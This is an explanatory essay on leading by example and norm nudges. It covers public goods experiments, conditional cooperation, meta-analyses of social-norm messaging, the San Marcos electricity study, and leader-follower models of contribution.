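# How a planner can shift a group's norms through its own actions

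## What is a nudge, and how can an actor's own conduct be one?

People in groups tend to do what they believe the others do, or what they believe the others expect of them, so anyone who wants to change a group's habits has to take those beliefs into account. Governments and employers can act directly by making rules, paying people or punishing them. A planner, as the term is used here, wants to change a group's behaviour but has no power to command, pay or punish. It can still behave differently where others will notice, and some of them may adjust. Economists study this as leading by example. Sociologists study tipping points, at which a small group overturns a settled custom, and computer scientists study multi-agent learning, in which several programs adapt to one another's behaviour.

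"Nudge" is a term from behavioural economics that the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised in their 2008 book *Nudge*. They define it as any feature of the setting in which people choose that predictably changes their behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing economic incentives. It must also be easy and cheap to avoid. In their best-known example, a cafeteria manager, who has to arrange the food somehow, puts the fruit at eye level and can expect more people to take it. Anyone who prefers junk food can still buy it at the same price. Banning the junk food would be an order, and discounting the fruit would be a payment. A talk about vitamins would be persuasion, which relies on people accepting the reasons they are given, whereas putting the fruit at eye level also affects people who never think about the matter.

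A cafeteria manager arranges the options that customers choose from. A planner without power is more like one of the customers, who controls only their own tray. Whether the planner can nudge others through its own choices depends on how much they care what it chooses.

### Norms and conventions

In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) distinguished descriptive norms, which are what people believe others in their group actually do, from injunctive norms, which are what they believe others in their group think one ought to do. They studied littering, where the two can easily differ. A filthy street is good evidence that people litter, even if nearly everyone who walks down it disapproves. The two kinds of norm also motivate people differently, since what most people do suggests what works, while what most people approve of suggests what will earn praise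 or blame.

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri makes nearly the same distinction, between empirical expectations (others do this) and normative expectations (others think I should). In her account, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), people follow a social norm provided they believe that enough of the relevant group follows it and thinks they should too. How many is enough varies from person to person.

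A planner's example can work only where people make their own behaviour depend on other people's. Most people brush their teeth in the morning whether or not they think their neighbours do, so a planner who conspicuously brushed or stopped brushing would change little. Moral rules also limit the effect of example, because other people's violations don't excuse one's own. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, observes that people accept "nobody else pays" as a reasonable excuse for not paying one's dues, but don't accept "the other soldiers did it" as an excuse for an atrocity.

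Conventions are the regularities in behaviour that depend most completely on other people. Each person follows a convention because the others do, and it could have been different. Driving on the right in the United States is a convention, but eating and sleeping are not, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, even though everybody does them. The philosopher David Lewis modelled the idea in 1969 with a game that *Convention for One Thought* (2026) reproduces. Two players each choose A or B, and each receives 1 if their choices match and 0 if they differ. Neither option is better in itself, but once a group has settled on A, anyone who switches alone does worse.

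Following a convention is therefore in a person's immediate interest, while following a social norm often is not. Bicchieri takes the use of sanctions to enforce norms as a sign of this. In *A systematic review of norm emergence in multi-agent systems*, Cordova, Taverner and colleagues (2024) cite the handshake as a convention and giving up a bus seat to an elderly passenger as a social norm. A convention can also become a social norm, as with their example of the Japanese bow, which began as a courtly gesture and became an obligation that now causes real offence when neglected.

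A planner's act most directly affects the descriptive norm, since it is one more instance of the behaviour. Its effect on the injunctive norm is less certain, because onlookers have to infer approval from conduct. They may well do so. Bicchieri describes an ingrained habit of inferring what people ought to do from what they do.

### The public goods game

Economists usually study the conflict between private and common interest with the public goods game. Four players each hold one token. Each decides how much of it to keep and how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among the four, whoever contributed. Since 1.6 divided by 4 is 0.4, player i, who contributes gᵢ, earns

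πᵢ = 1 − gᵢ + 0.4 × (g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄)

Suppose three players give their token and the fourth keeps it. The pot holds 3 tokens and grows to 4.8, so each player receives 1.2. The three givers end with 1.2 each, and the fourth, who still has the original token, ends with 2.2. If the fourth had given too, the pot would have grown to 6.4 and everyone would have ended with 1.6.

| Other players who give | Payoff from keeping | Payoff from giving |
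|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 1.6 |

In every row, a player earns 0.6 more by keeping the token than by giving it, because a kept token is worth 1 and a contributed token returns 0.4 to its giver, whatever the others do. But a contributed token produces 1.6 for the group, so players earn more when all four give (1.6 each) than when all four keep (1.0 each). The game is called linear because each further token has the same effect as the one before. A player who cares only about money gives nothing and becomes a free rider, someone who shares in the common benefit without contributing to it.

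Real players give more than that. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, tested whether they give because others do. In the experiment, 44 students in Zurich played in groups of four, with 20 tokens each and the same return of 0.4. Each student chose an ordinary contribution and also filled in a table with 21 rows, stating how much they would give for each average contribution by the other three members, from 0 to 20 tokens. A die roll then picked one member of each group to contribute according to the table, while the other three made their ordinary contributions. If those three had given 4, 6 and 8 tokens, the chosen member gave the amount entered for an average of 6, so any row could cost real money. The students played only once, so a student who offered more when others gave more could not have been building a reputation.

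Half of the students (22) were conditional cooperators, people who contribute more when others contribute more. Thirteen entered zero in every row. Six raised their contributions until the others' average reached about 10 tokens and then lowered them again, and the remaining three fitted none of these patterns. Most of the conditional cooperators gave slightly less than the others did. Only four of the 22 matched the others exactly throughout, and only 11.9 per cent of the entries in the 22 students' tables exceeded what the others were giving.

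### Why contributions decline

When people play the game over many rounds, contributions usually start at a moderate level and fall. Fischbacher and colleagues suggested that this might happen because people give a little less than they see others give, so contributions drop further each round. Players may also slowly learn that they earn more by keeping their money, but learning alone would not easily explain why contributions recovered when the experimenter restarted the game, as the economist James Andreoni reported in 1988.

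Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, tested this with 140 students. Each student filled in the contribution table and also played ten rounds in groups that changed every round, stating what they expected the others to give before seeing each result. Contributions fell in all six sessions. Fischbacher and Gächter then simulated the rounds with different kinds of player. When simulated players gave exactly what they expected others to give, contributions stayed at about 8 tokens, where the students had started, even when the simulated players formed expectations as the students had. When the simulated players followed the students' own tables, contributions fell much as they had in the laboratory.

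The economists summarised the average table as a contribution of 0.956 tokens plus 0.425 for every token that the others give on average. If everyone expects the last round's average to recur, a group that starts at 8 tokens falls to 4.4, then 2.8, then 2.1. The real decline was slower because people only partly revised their expectations towards what they had just seen. Replacing the varied population with identical average players barely changed the simulated decline until the last few rounds, when the identical players' contributions levelled off and the real players' kept falling. Free riders speed up the decline, but contributions would also fall in a group without any if its members matched one another imperfectly.

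Suppose a planner joins three such average players and gives all 20 tokens every round. By a rough calculation from the formula above, the other three settle at about 5.3 tokens each, compared with about 1.7 in a group of four average players with no planner. The planner's example therefore keeps contributions higher for as long as the planner continues, but the others still give far less than the planner does. It is also expensive, since each token the planner gives costs it 0.6 net. The calculation assumes that people in a repeated game behave as their tables imply, which the 2009 results support only approximately.

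### A regulator that forecasts, and a planner that plays

Researchers in multi-agent systems use "nudge" for at least two different arrangements. In one, the planner stays outside the group and supplies information. *Steering the aggregative behavior of noncooperative agents* (Shakarami, Cherukuri and Monshizadeh, 2020) considers a regulator who wants total demand, such as the electricity a fleet of plug-in cars draws while charging, to reach a target. The regulator cannot set the price and does not know the owners' costs, but it can broadcast a price forecast. The owners choose how much to consume before learning the actual price.

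They do not simply believe the forecast. Each agent has its own estimate of the price and a level of trust between 0 and 1, and acts on a blend of the two:

perceived price = trust × forecast + (1 − trust) × own estimate

Agents compare each forecast with the actual price. An agent's trust rises if the error was within its tolerance and falls if it was larger, so agents soon stop listening to a regulator that exaggerates wildly to influence them.

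Shakarami and colleagues solve this by confining the forecast to a band around the normal price, narrow enough that even the least tolerant agent's trust keeps growing. Within the band, the regulator raises the forecast when demand is above the target and lowers it when demand is below. The researchers prove that every agent reaches full trust in finite time. From then on, the agents respond to the forecast as though it were the price, and total demand converges to the target.

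The need for trust also limits which targets the regulator can reach. Suppose each of a thousand households cuts its demand by 2 units for every unit added to the forecast, and the band extends half a unit either way. The regulator can then shift total demand by at most 1,000 units up or down. If its target is further away, demand settles at the closest reachable point. Because the regulator doesn't know the agents' exact tolerances, it has to choose a cautious band, which further limits how far it can shift demand. Agents whose tolerance is smaller than ordinary price swings stop using the forecast and act on their own estimates.

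Shakarami and colleagues call this a nudge because the forecast restricts nobody and leaves the actual price alone. That fits the definition as worded. But the forecast that holds demand at the target will generally differ from the normal price, and the scheme never corrects the difference. The agents end up completely trusting a signal that is always slightly wrong, and they are slightly worse off because they consume amounts suited to a price they do not face. In the model, agents notice how large the errors are but not whether they all lean the same way. A household that kept records might notice the bias and trust the forecast less.

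In the other arrangement, the planner broadcasts nothing and acts as one of the players, as in simulations where a planner learns to contribute to a common pot. The other players see its contribution, or a total that includes it, and respond as they would to anyone else's. A contribution can't be inaccurate the way a forecast can, but the other players may still misjudge why someone made it.

### Does acting count as nudging?

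Thaler and Sunstein had people who arrange choices in mind, but a participant's own act also fits their definition in the linear public goods game. When the planner gives a token, every other player moves down one row in the table above and is 0.4 better off, whatever that player decides. The gap between keeping and giving is still 0.6. The planner has removed no option and changed no trade-off, and the other players lose nothing by ignoring the example.

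The definition also requires a predictable change in behaviour, so whether a planner's conduct is a nudge depends partly on the group. The rules of the game do not guarantee such a change. If players cared only about their own money, the planner's token would be a gift that did not affect their behaviour. It becomes a nudge because roughly half of the people in the Zurich experiments give more when others do.

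To count as a nudge, the planner's giving must also be unconditional. If the planner promised to add one token for every token the others put in, each token contributed would return 0.8 to its giver rather than 0.4, and the planner would be paying people to contribute. A threat to stop giving if the others contribute less would likewise be a mild punishment. Real planners may find it hard to keep this distinction clear over many rounds, since the others can come to suspect a condition that nobody has stated.

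The planner's gift can be a nudge even if it changes what people want, at least for those who care about norms. Bicchieri argues that an accepted norm of cooperation turns a dilemma into something like a coordination game, in which a person who expects others to cooperate prefers to cooperate as well. Conditional cooperators may well experience the gift in this way. But any nudge must change people's inclinations to change their behaviour. Thaler and Sunstein's condition concerns economic incentives, and the gift does not change the money at stake in giving or keeping.

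A planner's conduct fits the definition of a nudge less closely in Lewis's coordination game. If there are two players and the planner is sure to choose B, the other player gets 1 for choosing B and 0 for choosing A. The planner's choice determines which option has the higher payoff, even though the planner has not changed the rules or offered a reward. The other player needs only an interest in the payoff to follow, not a sense of fairness or a wish to conform.

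In a larger group, the planner's switch changes incentives less, but it still changes them. Suppose ten people, including the planner, meet in random pairs and all choose A, so that A pays 1 and B pays nothing. If the planner alone switches to B, each of the others meets a B-player one time in nine, so A pays 8/9 and B pays 1/9. That change in incentives is perhaps small enough to satisfy the definition of a nudge, but it is also too small to give anyone a reason to switch. If four others had already moved to B when the planner joined them, each of the five people still choosing A would face five B-players among nine possible partners, and B would pay 5/9 against 4/9 for A. The planner's switch has the most influence when it reverses which choice is more profitable, and in that case it resembles a change in prices more than it resembles placing fruit at eye level.

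## How well does it work to tell people what others do?

A planner that wants to change people's beliefs about what their group does can simply tell them what others do. Hotels leave cards in bathrooms saying that most guests reuse their towels, and tax offices write to late payers that most people pay on time. Behavioural scientists use the term "norm nudge" for a message about what others do or approve of. A norm nudge costs very little to send and can reach millions of people, whereas a planner that sets an example has to spend the money or effort that the behaviour requires. Setting an example is therefore worthwhile only if it works better than a message, or works where a message can't.

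### When a message can change behaviour

Like an example, a message can work only where people's choices depend on what they believe others do or approve of. Traffic rules are the clearest case in Bicchieri's *Norm nudging*. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on 3 September 1967, it ran a massive media campaign, partly to inform drivers and partly so that each would expect the others to switch.

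The message also has to change what people expect. It is most likely to do so when they are mistaken about one another, like students who think their classmates drink more than they do. But people interpret messages to suit themselves. Those who hear that "the majority" of a city's residents got a flu vaccine may take that to mean 51 per cent or 90 per cent, and anyone who would rather skip the vaccine has a reason to choose the lower figure.

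People also infer approval from good conduct more readily than they infer good conduct from approval. Bicchieri and colleagues told participants about a game in which players rolled a die in private and earned money by reporting a five. Participants who learned that most players had not lied concluded that most disapproved of lying, but those who learned that most players disapproved of lying concluded that a good many had lied anyway. This gives a planner some reason to prefer acting well to praising good behaviour.

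Finally, people have to care about the group that the message describes. Guests at an American hotel reused more towels after reading that most guests did, and more still when the card referred to guests who had stayed in the same room. Other researchers tried the same wording on Europeans and found no effect. A message can also do harm if it describes bad behaviour as common. Bicchieri notes that campaigns that call corruption both common and widely condemned tend to backfire, because people assume that common behaviour is acceptable.

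### The San Marcos electricity experiment

*The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms* (Schultz, Nolan and colleagues, 2007) is the best-known demonstration that a norm nudge can backfire. The researchers chose 290 households in San Marcos, California, whose electricity meters were visible from outside, and read the meters themselves. They left a note on each door giving the household's recent consumption, the neighbourhood average and some tips for saving energy, then left a second note a week later. For a random half of the households, they also drew a face on the note, happy if the household had used less than average and sad if it had used more.

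| Household's earlier use | Note | Before (kWh a day) | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above average | Average only | 21.47 | 20.25 | −1.22 |
| Below average | Average only | 10.38 | 11.27 | +0.89 |
| Above average | Average and sad face | 20.63 | 18.91 | −1.72 |
| Below average | Average and happy face | 10.34 | 10.58 | +0.24 |

Households that had used little electricity used more after learning the average, which psychologists call a boomerang effect. A descriptive norm moves people towards it from both sides, and people who learn they have been unusually frugal may relax. Among households whose notes had no face, the increase by low users nearly cancelled out the savings by high users. The 64 high users saved about 78 kWh a day and the 79 low users used about 70 kWh more, for a net saving of roughly 0.05 kWh a day per household. With the faces, the net saving was about 0.6 kWh,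 or 4 per cent.

The experiment had no group that received no note, so the boomerang effect is less certain than its fame suggests. Household consumption fluctuates. Some households that use less than average in one fortnight are on holiday, and their use will rise afterwards with or without a note. High users' consumption will tend to fall for the same reason. This is called regression to the mean. To account for it, *The power of regression to the mean* (2015) added groups that received no message to similar experiments on fruit and snacks.

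Comparing low users who got the happy face with those who saw only the average partly controls for regression to the mean, since both groups started at nearly the same level and were equally exposed to it. Consumption rose by 0.24 kWh with the face and 0.89 kWh without it. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the difference of 0.65 has a standard error of about 0.45, so it could easily be chance. In the final readings, three weeks after the second note, the difference was 0.88 with a standard error of about 0.43, which is just statistically significant by the usual standard. The face probably had some effect, but the evidence that the average alone made frugal households less frugal is fairly weak.

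### Home energy reports

Opower, a company started in 2008, turned the idea into a business by mailing households regular reports on their energy use. According to J-PAL's *Opower*, the reports compared each home with 100 neighbours of similar floor area and the same type of heating, and gave advice on saving energy. They also included the approval message that had seemed to prevent the boomerang. Utilities randomly assigned some households to receive no reports, so regression to the mean can't explain the difference between the groups. Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2018), in a retrospective with the same title as their experiment, put the average saving at 2 to 5 per cent across more than 100 such roll-outs. Some of that saving may come from the advice rather than the comparison with neighbours.

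The effect wears off between reports. Allcott and Rogers (2012), in *The Short Run and Long Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions*, examined daily meter data from 122,000 households and found that people cut their consumption sharply within days of receiving one of the first reports, then began to use more again. After the reports stopped altogether, roughly half of the saving remained, according to the 2018 retrospective.

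The retrospective also describes a group of households that used more electricity after the reports began. They were politically conservative, consumed more than their neighbours, gave nothing to environmental organisations and did not pay for renewable energy. Schultz and colleagues suggest that these households saw saving energy as something other kinds of people do. That fits Bicchieri's point about caring for the group, and it would apply equally to a planner who set an example for people on the other side of a political divide.

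### How large are the effects of nudges?

Researchers disagree about how well nudges work, including norm messages. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combined 447 estimates from 212 publications and found an average effect of d = 0.43. Here d is the difference between two groups' average outcomes, divided by the standard deviation of individual outcomes. With an effect of that size, about 67 per cent of the people who were nudged would do better than the average person who was not, compared with 50 per cent if the nudge did nothing.

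Mertens and colleagues also found what they called moderate publication bias, meaning that trials with positive results were more likely to be published. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) called the bias severe in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. They reanalysed the data with a method that averages over several statistical models. Some of these models estimate how much more likely significant results are to be published, and others use the fact that small trials tend to report bigger effects than large ones. The average effect fell to 0.04. For nudges that provide information, which include norm messages, it fell from 0.25 to 0.00.

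The title of that reanalysis fits information nudges better than nudges as a whole. For information nudges, the data favoured an average effect of zero over a nonzero one by about 34 to 1. For all nudges together, the data hardly favoured either. Maier and colleagues also found that effects varied from trial to trial, so some nudges may work even if the average one doesn't.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) bases its objection on that variation. Of the published estimates, 91 per cent are positive. The correction assumes that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, so a curve centred near zero implies that many nudges did harm but went unpublished. The same published estimates could arise if most nudges did almost nothing, a few did a lot and hardly any did harm. Replication Index therefore averages only the positive half of the corrected curve and gets 0.26.

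That number is less encouraging than it looks, because the upper half of any curve centred on zero has a positive average. A planner can't aim for the upper half without knowing what the successful nudges have in common. But it is fair to complain that a single average hides too much, and Data Colada, a blog on research methods, made the same complaint about the original meta-analysis. One of the 447 estimates, a very large d of 3.08, comes from a cafeteria that served larger portions, which has little to do with whether a letter about the neighbours' electricity use saves electricity. That d was also inflated, because many diners finished their plates and so had identical scores, which shrank the standard deviation.

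DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided much of the statistical argument by using trials that nobody had selected for publication. Two American "nudge units", teams that test behavioural interventions for government agencies, shared the results of every trial they had run. The final sample had 126 trials covering 23 million people. On average, nudges raised the share of people who did what the nudge encouraged by 1.4 percentage points in the nudge units' trials, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals.

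Sample size helps to explain the gap. In the 2020 working-paper version of *RCTs to Scale*, the median group that received a nudge had 484 people in the journal trials and 10,006 in the government ones. A typical journal trial could reliably detect only effects of 6.3 points or more. If a nudge adds 1.4 points, a trial that small will usually find nothing significant, and any significant effect it does find will be exaggerated by chance. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 per cent of the gap to selective publication made worse by small samples, and most of the remainder to differences between the nudges. Journal trials more often involved in-person contact, for instance, while governments mostly sent letters and emails.

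The 1.4-point effect covers reminders and simplified forms as well as norm messages, so it doesn't show what a norm message achieves alone. It does suggest that a planner should expect a cheap nudge on a large scale to have a small effect, which may still be worth having because another letter costs almost nothing.

### The current estimate for norm messages

In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging*, Papakonstantinou, Flecke and colleagues (2025) combined 89 randomised trials of norm messages about health, with 85,759 participants. The trials covered topics such as diet, vaccination, drinking and antibiotic prescribing. The average effect was d = 0.14 before correcting for publication bias and 0.01 afterwards, with a plausible range from 0.00 to 0.09. After the correction, no type of message, means of delivery or audience stood out.

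Similar messages had different effects in different trials. Letters comparing medical professionals' prescribing with others' had an effect of 0.19 after six months. Letters telling English medical practices that they were in the minority whose antibiotic prescribing had risen had made no difference after a year. Text messages telling women in a London borough how many others had attended cervical screening had an effect of 0.01.

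Few of the trials checked whether the message had changed what people believed about others. An average effect near zero could therefore mean that people ignored or disbelieved the messages, or that they believed them and didn't care. If they ignored or disbelieved the messages, a planner might still influence them by acting where they can see it, but if they don't care what others do, the planner's example will fail too.

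The evidence on environmental behaviour is similar. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, reanalysed 144 estimates from 91 field studies that a 2019 review collected. Correcting for bias reduced the average improvement from 0.077 to 0.008 in the 32 estimates for messages comparing people with others. The corrected average for all interventions together was zero, but this result depended heavily on treating the larger effects in small studies as a sign of bias. Small studies might instead have larger effects because their researchers took more trouble over each participant. When Hardaker and colleagues left out the models that make this adjustment, the overall evidence became inconclusive, though the evidence on comparisons with others still leaned towards zero effect.

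These averages don't necessarily contradict Opower's results. The San Marcos households used about 15 kWh a day, with a standard deviation of 7.1. A 2 per cent saving there would be 0.3 kWh, or d = 0.04, well within the range that Hardaker and colleagues consider plausible for social comparison. An effect that small is too slight to notice in any one street and takes tens of thousands of households to measure, but it adds up over a country. The most reasonable estimate at present is that the average norm message has very little effect, and that some messages have small real effects that nobody can yet predict reliably.

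### A norm displayed by artificial agents

A norm message normally reports on real people. Feng, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change*, tested whether a group of AI agents could supply the norm instead. Participants read about the charity Save the Children and chose how much of their five-dollar fee to donate. They then joined an online chat with five agents that spoke in favour of donating, and chose again. The agents ran on scripts and the language model GPT-4. Their profiles resembled the participant's own in ethnicity, gender, age and occupation for some participants, and differed for the others.

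The average donation rose from $0.23 to $1.04 with similar agents, and 8 of 13 participants gave more. With dissimilar agents, it rose from $0.16 to $0.38, and 4 of 16 gave more. One participant in the similar-agent group said, "I felt if others are doing it, I should do the same."

The experiment was a pilot with 29 participants and a single short conversation. It had no control group that chose twice without a conversation in between, so some of the increase may have come from spending time thinking about children in need. The agents also gave arguments for donating, so the experiment can't separate the effect of their example from that of ordinary persuasion. The comparison between similar and dissimilar agents is more informative, because participants were randomly assigned to one or the other. It suggests that people respond more to a group that resembles them, even when its members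 are artificial.

### Where there is no norm to report

Planners often most want to encourage behaviour that few people yet practise. *Why should I when no one else does?* (Schorn, 2024) reviewed attempts to promote sustainable behaviour in these circumstances. Telling people truthfully that few others do something may discourage them from doing it. Telling them that most people approve of it is less persuasive than it sounds, given how readily Bicchieri's participants assumed that others didn't do what they said was right. Falsely claiming that many people already do it may work until someone checks.

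One honest alternative is to report that a behavior is becoming more common. The 2018 retrospective by Schultz and colleagues cites evidence that a small but quickly rising share of people can motivate others, while a large but falling share does not. *Unpacking Dynamic Norms*, a meta-analysis by Reintgen Kamphuisen, Bouman and van der Werff (2026), found that messages about growing norms worked better when they also mentioned approval. The effects may still be small. Regression to the Meat's *Burdens of proof for dynamic norms interventions* cites a pooled estimate of d = 0.07 for the effect of such messages on people's preference for vegetarian meals. It also cites a study in British university cafeterias where diners became less likely to buy vegetarian meals after signs with these messages went up.

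Even a message that a behaviour is spreading is truthful only if somebody has started doing it. A planner can be the first, leading by example. If nobody in a four-player public goods game contributes, the only truthful message about the group's behaviour is that nobody contributes. If the planner is one of the four players and contributes its own token, a quarter of the group is contributing, and the other three can see it.

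## Why do people follow someone who goes first, and how far?

A planner that puts its token into the common pot gives the other players no financial reason to do the same, yet some people follow. To find out why, economists change the public goods game so that one randomly chosen player contributes first and the others see that contribution before choosing their own. They compare these groups with groups in which everybody contributes at once. Because the leader is chosen at random, any difference comes from the order of play and the example rather than the leader's charm, rank or reputation.

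### Three reasons to follow

People may follow out of reciprocity. A leader who gives does the others a favour, and some will want to return it, or will feel uncomfortable ending up richer than someone who was generous. If the leader gives little, the same feelings may lead followers to give less than they would have with no leader.

A leader can also change what followers expect of one another. Conditional cooperators who want to give about as much as everyone else have to guess how much that will be. Once the leader has given 15 tokens, each follower knows that the others have seen that number too. A follower who feels nothing towards the leader may still give 15 tokens because the other followers now seem likely to.

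Even people who care only about their own money may follow a leader who knows something they don't. The economist Benjamin Hermalin made this argument about work teams in 1998. Suppose only the leader knows whether a project is worth everyone's effort. The leader can say it is, but the others may suspect the leader would say so anyway to make them work. A leader who starts working long hours is more convincing, because that effort would be wasted on a bad project. Charities may benefit in the same way when they announce a large first gift, because the donor has probably looked into how the charity spends its money.

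Going first can also make others give less. If a village needs one well and somebody has already paid for most of it, the neighbours have less reason to pay. Economists call actions substitutes when more by one actor makes others want to do less, and complements when it makes them want to do more. Jack and Recalde (2013), in *Local leadership and the voluntary provision of public goods*, cite a 1994 argument by the economist Hal Varian that when contributions are substitutes, a leader will give little and leave the rest to others. This can't happen in the linear public goods game, because each token is worth the same however many are already in the pot.

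### When only the leader knows what a contribution is worth

Reciprocity and signalling can both lead people to follow a leader, so seeing them follow isn't enough to tell which is responsible. Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2007), in *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games*, separated the two by changing what the follower knew. They put 192 students in Nottingham into pairs of one leader and one follower. Each student could keep 40 pence or give it up, in which case both members of the pair received 0, 30 or 60 pence with equal probability.

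At 60 pence, giving pays whatever the other person does, and at 0 it only wastes money. The dilemma arises at 30 pence, when giving loses the giver 10 pence but gains the pair 20. In some sessions both players knew the amount, and in others only the leader did. In half the sessions of each kind, the follower saw the leader's choice before choosing. The students played 18 rounds and changed partners every round, so they had little chance to build a reputation.

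When only the leader knows the amount, selfish players can end up cooperating. If the follower copies whatever the leader does, the leader does best to give when the amount is 30 pence, because each player then receives 60 pence instead of 40. When the amount is 0, the leader does best to keep the money. A follower who sees the leader give can therefore infer that the amount is 30 or 60 pence, which averages 45 and is better than keeping 40. A follower who sees the leader keep the money can infer that giving is worthless, so copying the leader is in the follower's own interest in both cases.

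The students behaved much like this. Followers copied 81 per cent of the leaders' gifts and 92 per cent of their refusals. At 30 pence, leaders gave 75 per cent of the time when the follower could see their choice and 15 per cent when the follower could not. Total contributions were about 50 per cent higher when the choice was visible. Followers would usually have kept their money if they had known that the amount was 30 pence, so the leader's gift helped the pair partly because it did not reveal exactly how much a contribution was worth.

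Leading made no significant difference to total contributions when both players knew the amount. At 30 pence, a third of followers gave after the leader gave, and none gave after the leader kept the money. But a leader who gives loses 10 pence for certain and gains 30 only if the follower gives too, so a one-in-three chance of that only just covers the loss. Leaders gave 27 per cent of the time and followers 9 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for followers who couldn't see what the leader had done.

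Potters and colleagues conclude that signalling, more than reciprocity, made leading effective in their experiment. Followers gave so little because most leaders had set a bad example, which a planner would not do. But even if every leader had given at 30 pence and a third of followers had still reciprocated, followers would have given 33 per cent of the time, only slightly more than the 27 per cent when they did not see the leader's choice.

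Signalling is also harder for a planner that always gives. The leaders' gifts were informative because leaders kept their money when a contribution was worthless. If people know that a planner supports every project, they learn nothing about any particular one from its support. A planner that wants to be believed has to let people see it turn down bad projects. This still counts as nudging in the sense used here, because the planner's giving depends on the quality of the project and not on whether the others give.

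### How many free riders will followers put up with?

In *Leading-by-example*, Eisenkopf and Kölpin (2023) model how reciprocity could make a leader effective even when everybody knows what a contribution is worth. Each of N players has one token to give or keep, and each token given pays q to every member of the group. Players care about money but also dislike inequality. A player who gives feels a loss of α times the share of the other members who keep their tokens, because those members are richer. A player who keeps a token feels a loss of β times the share of the others who give. Being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead, so α is at least as large as β.

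Free riders in the model have a β of zero and never mind being ahead. Conditional cooperators have a β greater than 1 − q, so their discomfort at being the only one to keep a token outweighs the money they save. Let x be the share of free riders that a conditional cooperator expects among the other members, and suppose that all the other conditional cooperators give. Giving costs 1 − q in money and αx in resentment, and keeping costs β(1 − x) in guilt. A conditional cooperator therefore gives if

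1 − q + αx < β(1 − x), which means x < (q − 1 + β) / (α + β)

With q = 0.5, α = 1 and β = 0.8, the limit is 0.3/1.8, or about 0.17, so conditional cooperators give only if they expect fewer than about one in six of the others to be free riders.

Suppose a leader goes first and gives. A follower has N − 1 fellow members and is sure of one of them, so only N − 2 could be free riders. The limit on the share of free riders that followers can accept among those who remain therefore rises by a factor of (N − 1)/(N − 2). If the leader keeps the token, followers are already sure of one free rider, and the limit falls.

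| Group size | Limit with no leader | Limit if the leader gives | Limit if the leader keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.25 | Nobody follows |
| 20 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

In a group of four, each follower has three fellow members, including the leader. If the leader keeps the token, a third of them have already refused to give, which is more than any conditional cooperator in this example will accept. In a group of 20, the leader matters much less, and keeping the token reduces giving more than contributing it increases giving. Followers near the limit of what they will accept already expected most people to give, so a refusal changes their expectations more than a gift does.

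The model also explains why a selfish person might lead. Suppose a group of four expects 20 per cent of its members to be free riders. That is above 0.17 but below 0.25, so the conditional cooperators will give only if the leader does. If the leader gives, the three followers are expected to add 2.4 tokens, bringing the pot to 3.4 and paying each member 1.7. Even after subtracting 0.2 for resentment of the free riders, the leader does better than by keeping the token and ending with 1. β plays no part in the decision. But followers who keep their token earn 2.7, which raises the followers' average to 1.9, more than the leader earns. Economists call this gap the "leader's curse".

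Real people are less easily put off by free riders than the players in this model. In the game from the Zurich experiments, with four players and a return of 0.4, the limit can't exceed 0.2 without a leader or 0.3 with one, whatever values α and β take within the model's rules. About 30 per cent of the Zurich students were free riders, so the model implies that conditional cooperators among them would almost never give, even after a good example. Actual conditional cooperators give part of their money, which the model doesn't allow.

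The weak effect in large groups also depends on the assumption that everyone knows how common free riders are. Eisenkopf and Kölpin point out that strangers don't know this, and may take the leader's gift as a sign that people in the group tend to be generous. One person's gift is just as good a sign in a group of 20 as in a group of four.

### How much do followers give?

To test the model, Eisenkopf and Kölpin collected the original data from 14 laboratory studies, ten of them in Germany. All the studies kept the same people together throughout and chose at least some leaders at random. The data covered 248 groups with a leader and 179 without. Groups without a leader contributed 38 per cent of their money on average. Groups with one contributed 51 per cent, with leaders giving 60 per cent and followers 48 per cent. When Eisenkopf and Kölpin compared groups only with others in the same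 study, a leader raised contributions by about 11 percentage points.

The results varied widely between studies. Contributions were higher with a leader in eight of the 12 comparisons and lower in four. They rose from 30 per cent without a leader to 61 per cent with one in Konstanz, but fell from 56 to 49 per cent in Aachen. Some of this variation is probably due to chance, because most studies had between eight and 20 groups of each kind. Even so, a planner can't count on getting the average result in any one group.

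Followers gave about 0.7 percentage points more for each additional point that the leader gave. *Leading-by-example in public goods experiments* (Eichenseer, 2023), a separate meta-analysis, found that followers contribute about 79 per cent as much as their leader. The ratio in Eisenkopf and Kölpin's data is almost the same, at 48 to 60, or 80 per cent, but this agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems because the two analyses cover much of the same literature.

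The 0.7 may overstate how much followers respond to the leader. Although leaders were assigned at random, they chose how much to give. After the first round, they may have given more if their followers had been generous and less if their followers had been stingy. Some of the connection between leaders' and followers' contributions would then come from leaders responding to followers.

Leaders had less influence in larger groups, as the model predicts. Eisenkopf and Kölpin estimate that for each extra point the leader gave, a follower gave about 0.8 points more in a group of three, 0.7 in a group of four and 0.5 in a group of six. The overall gain from having a leader fell from about 18 points in groups of three to roughly nothing in groups of six. But only two of the studies used groups of six, and those groups contributed around 70 per cent or more even without a leader, so a leader had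 less room to raise their contributions.

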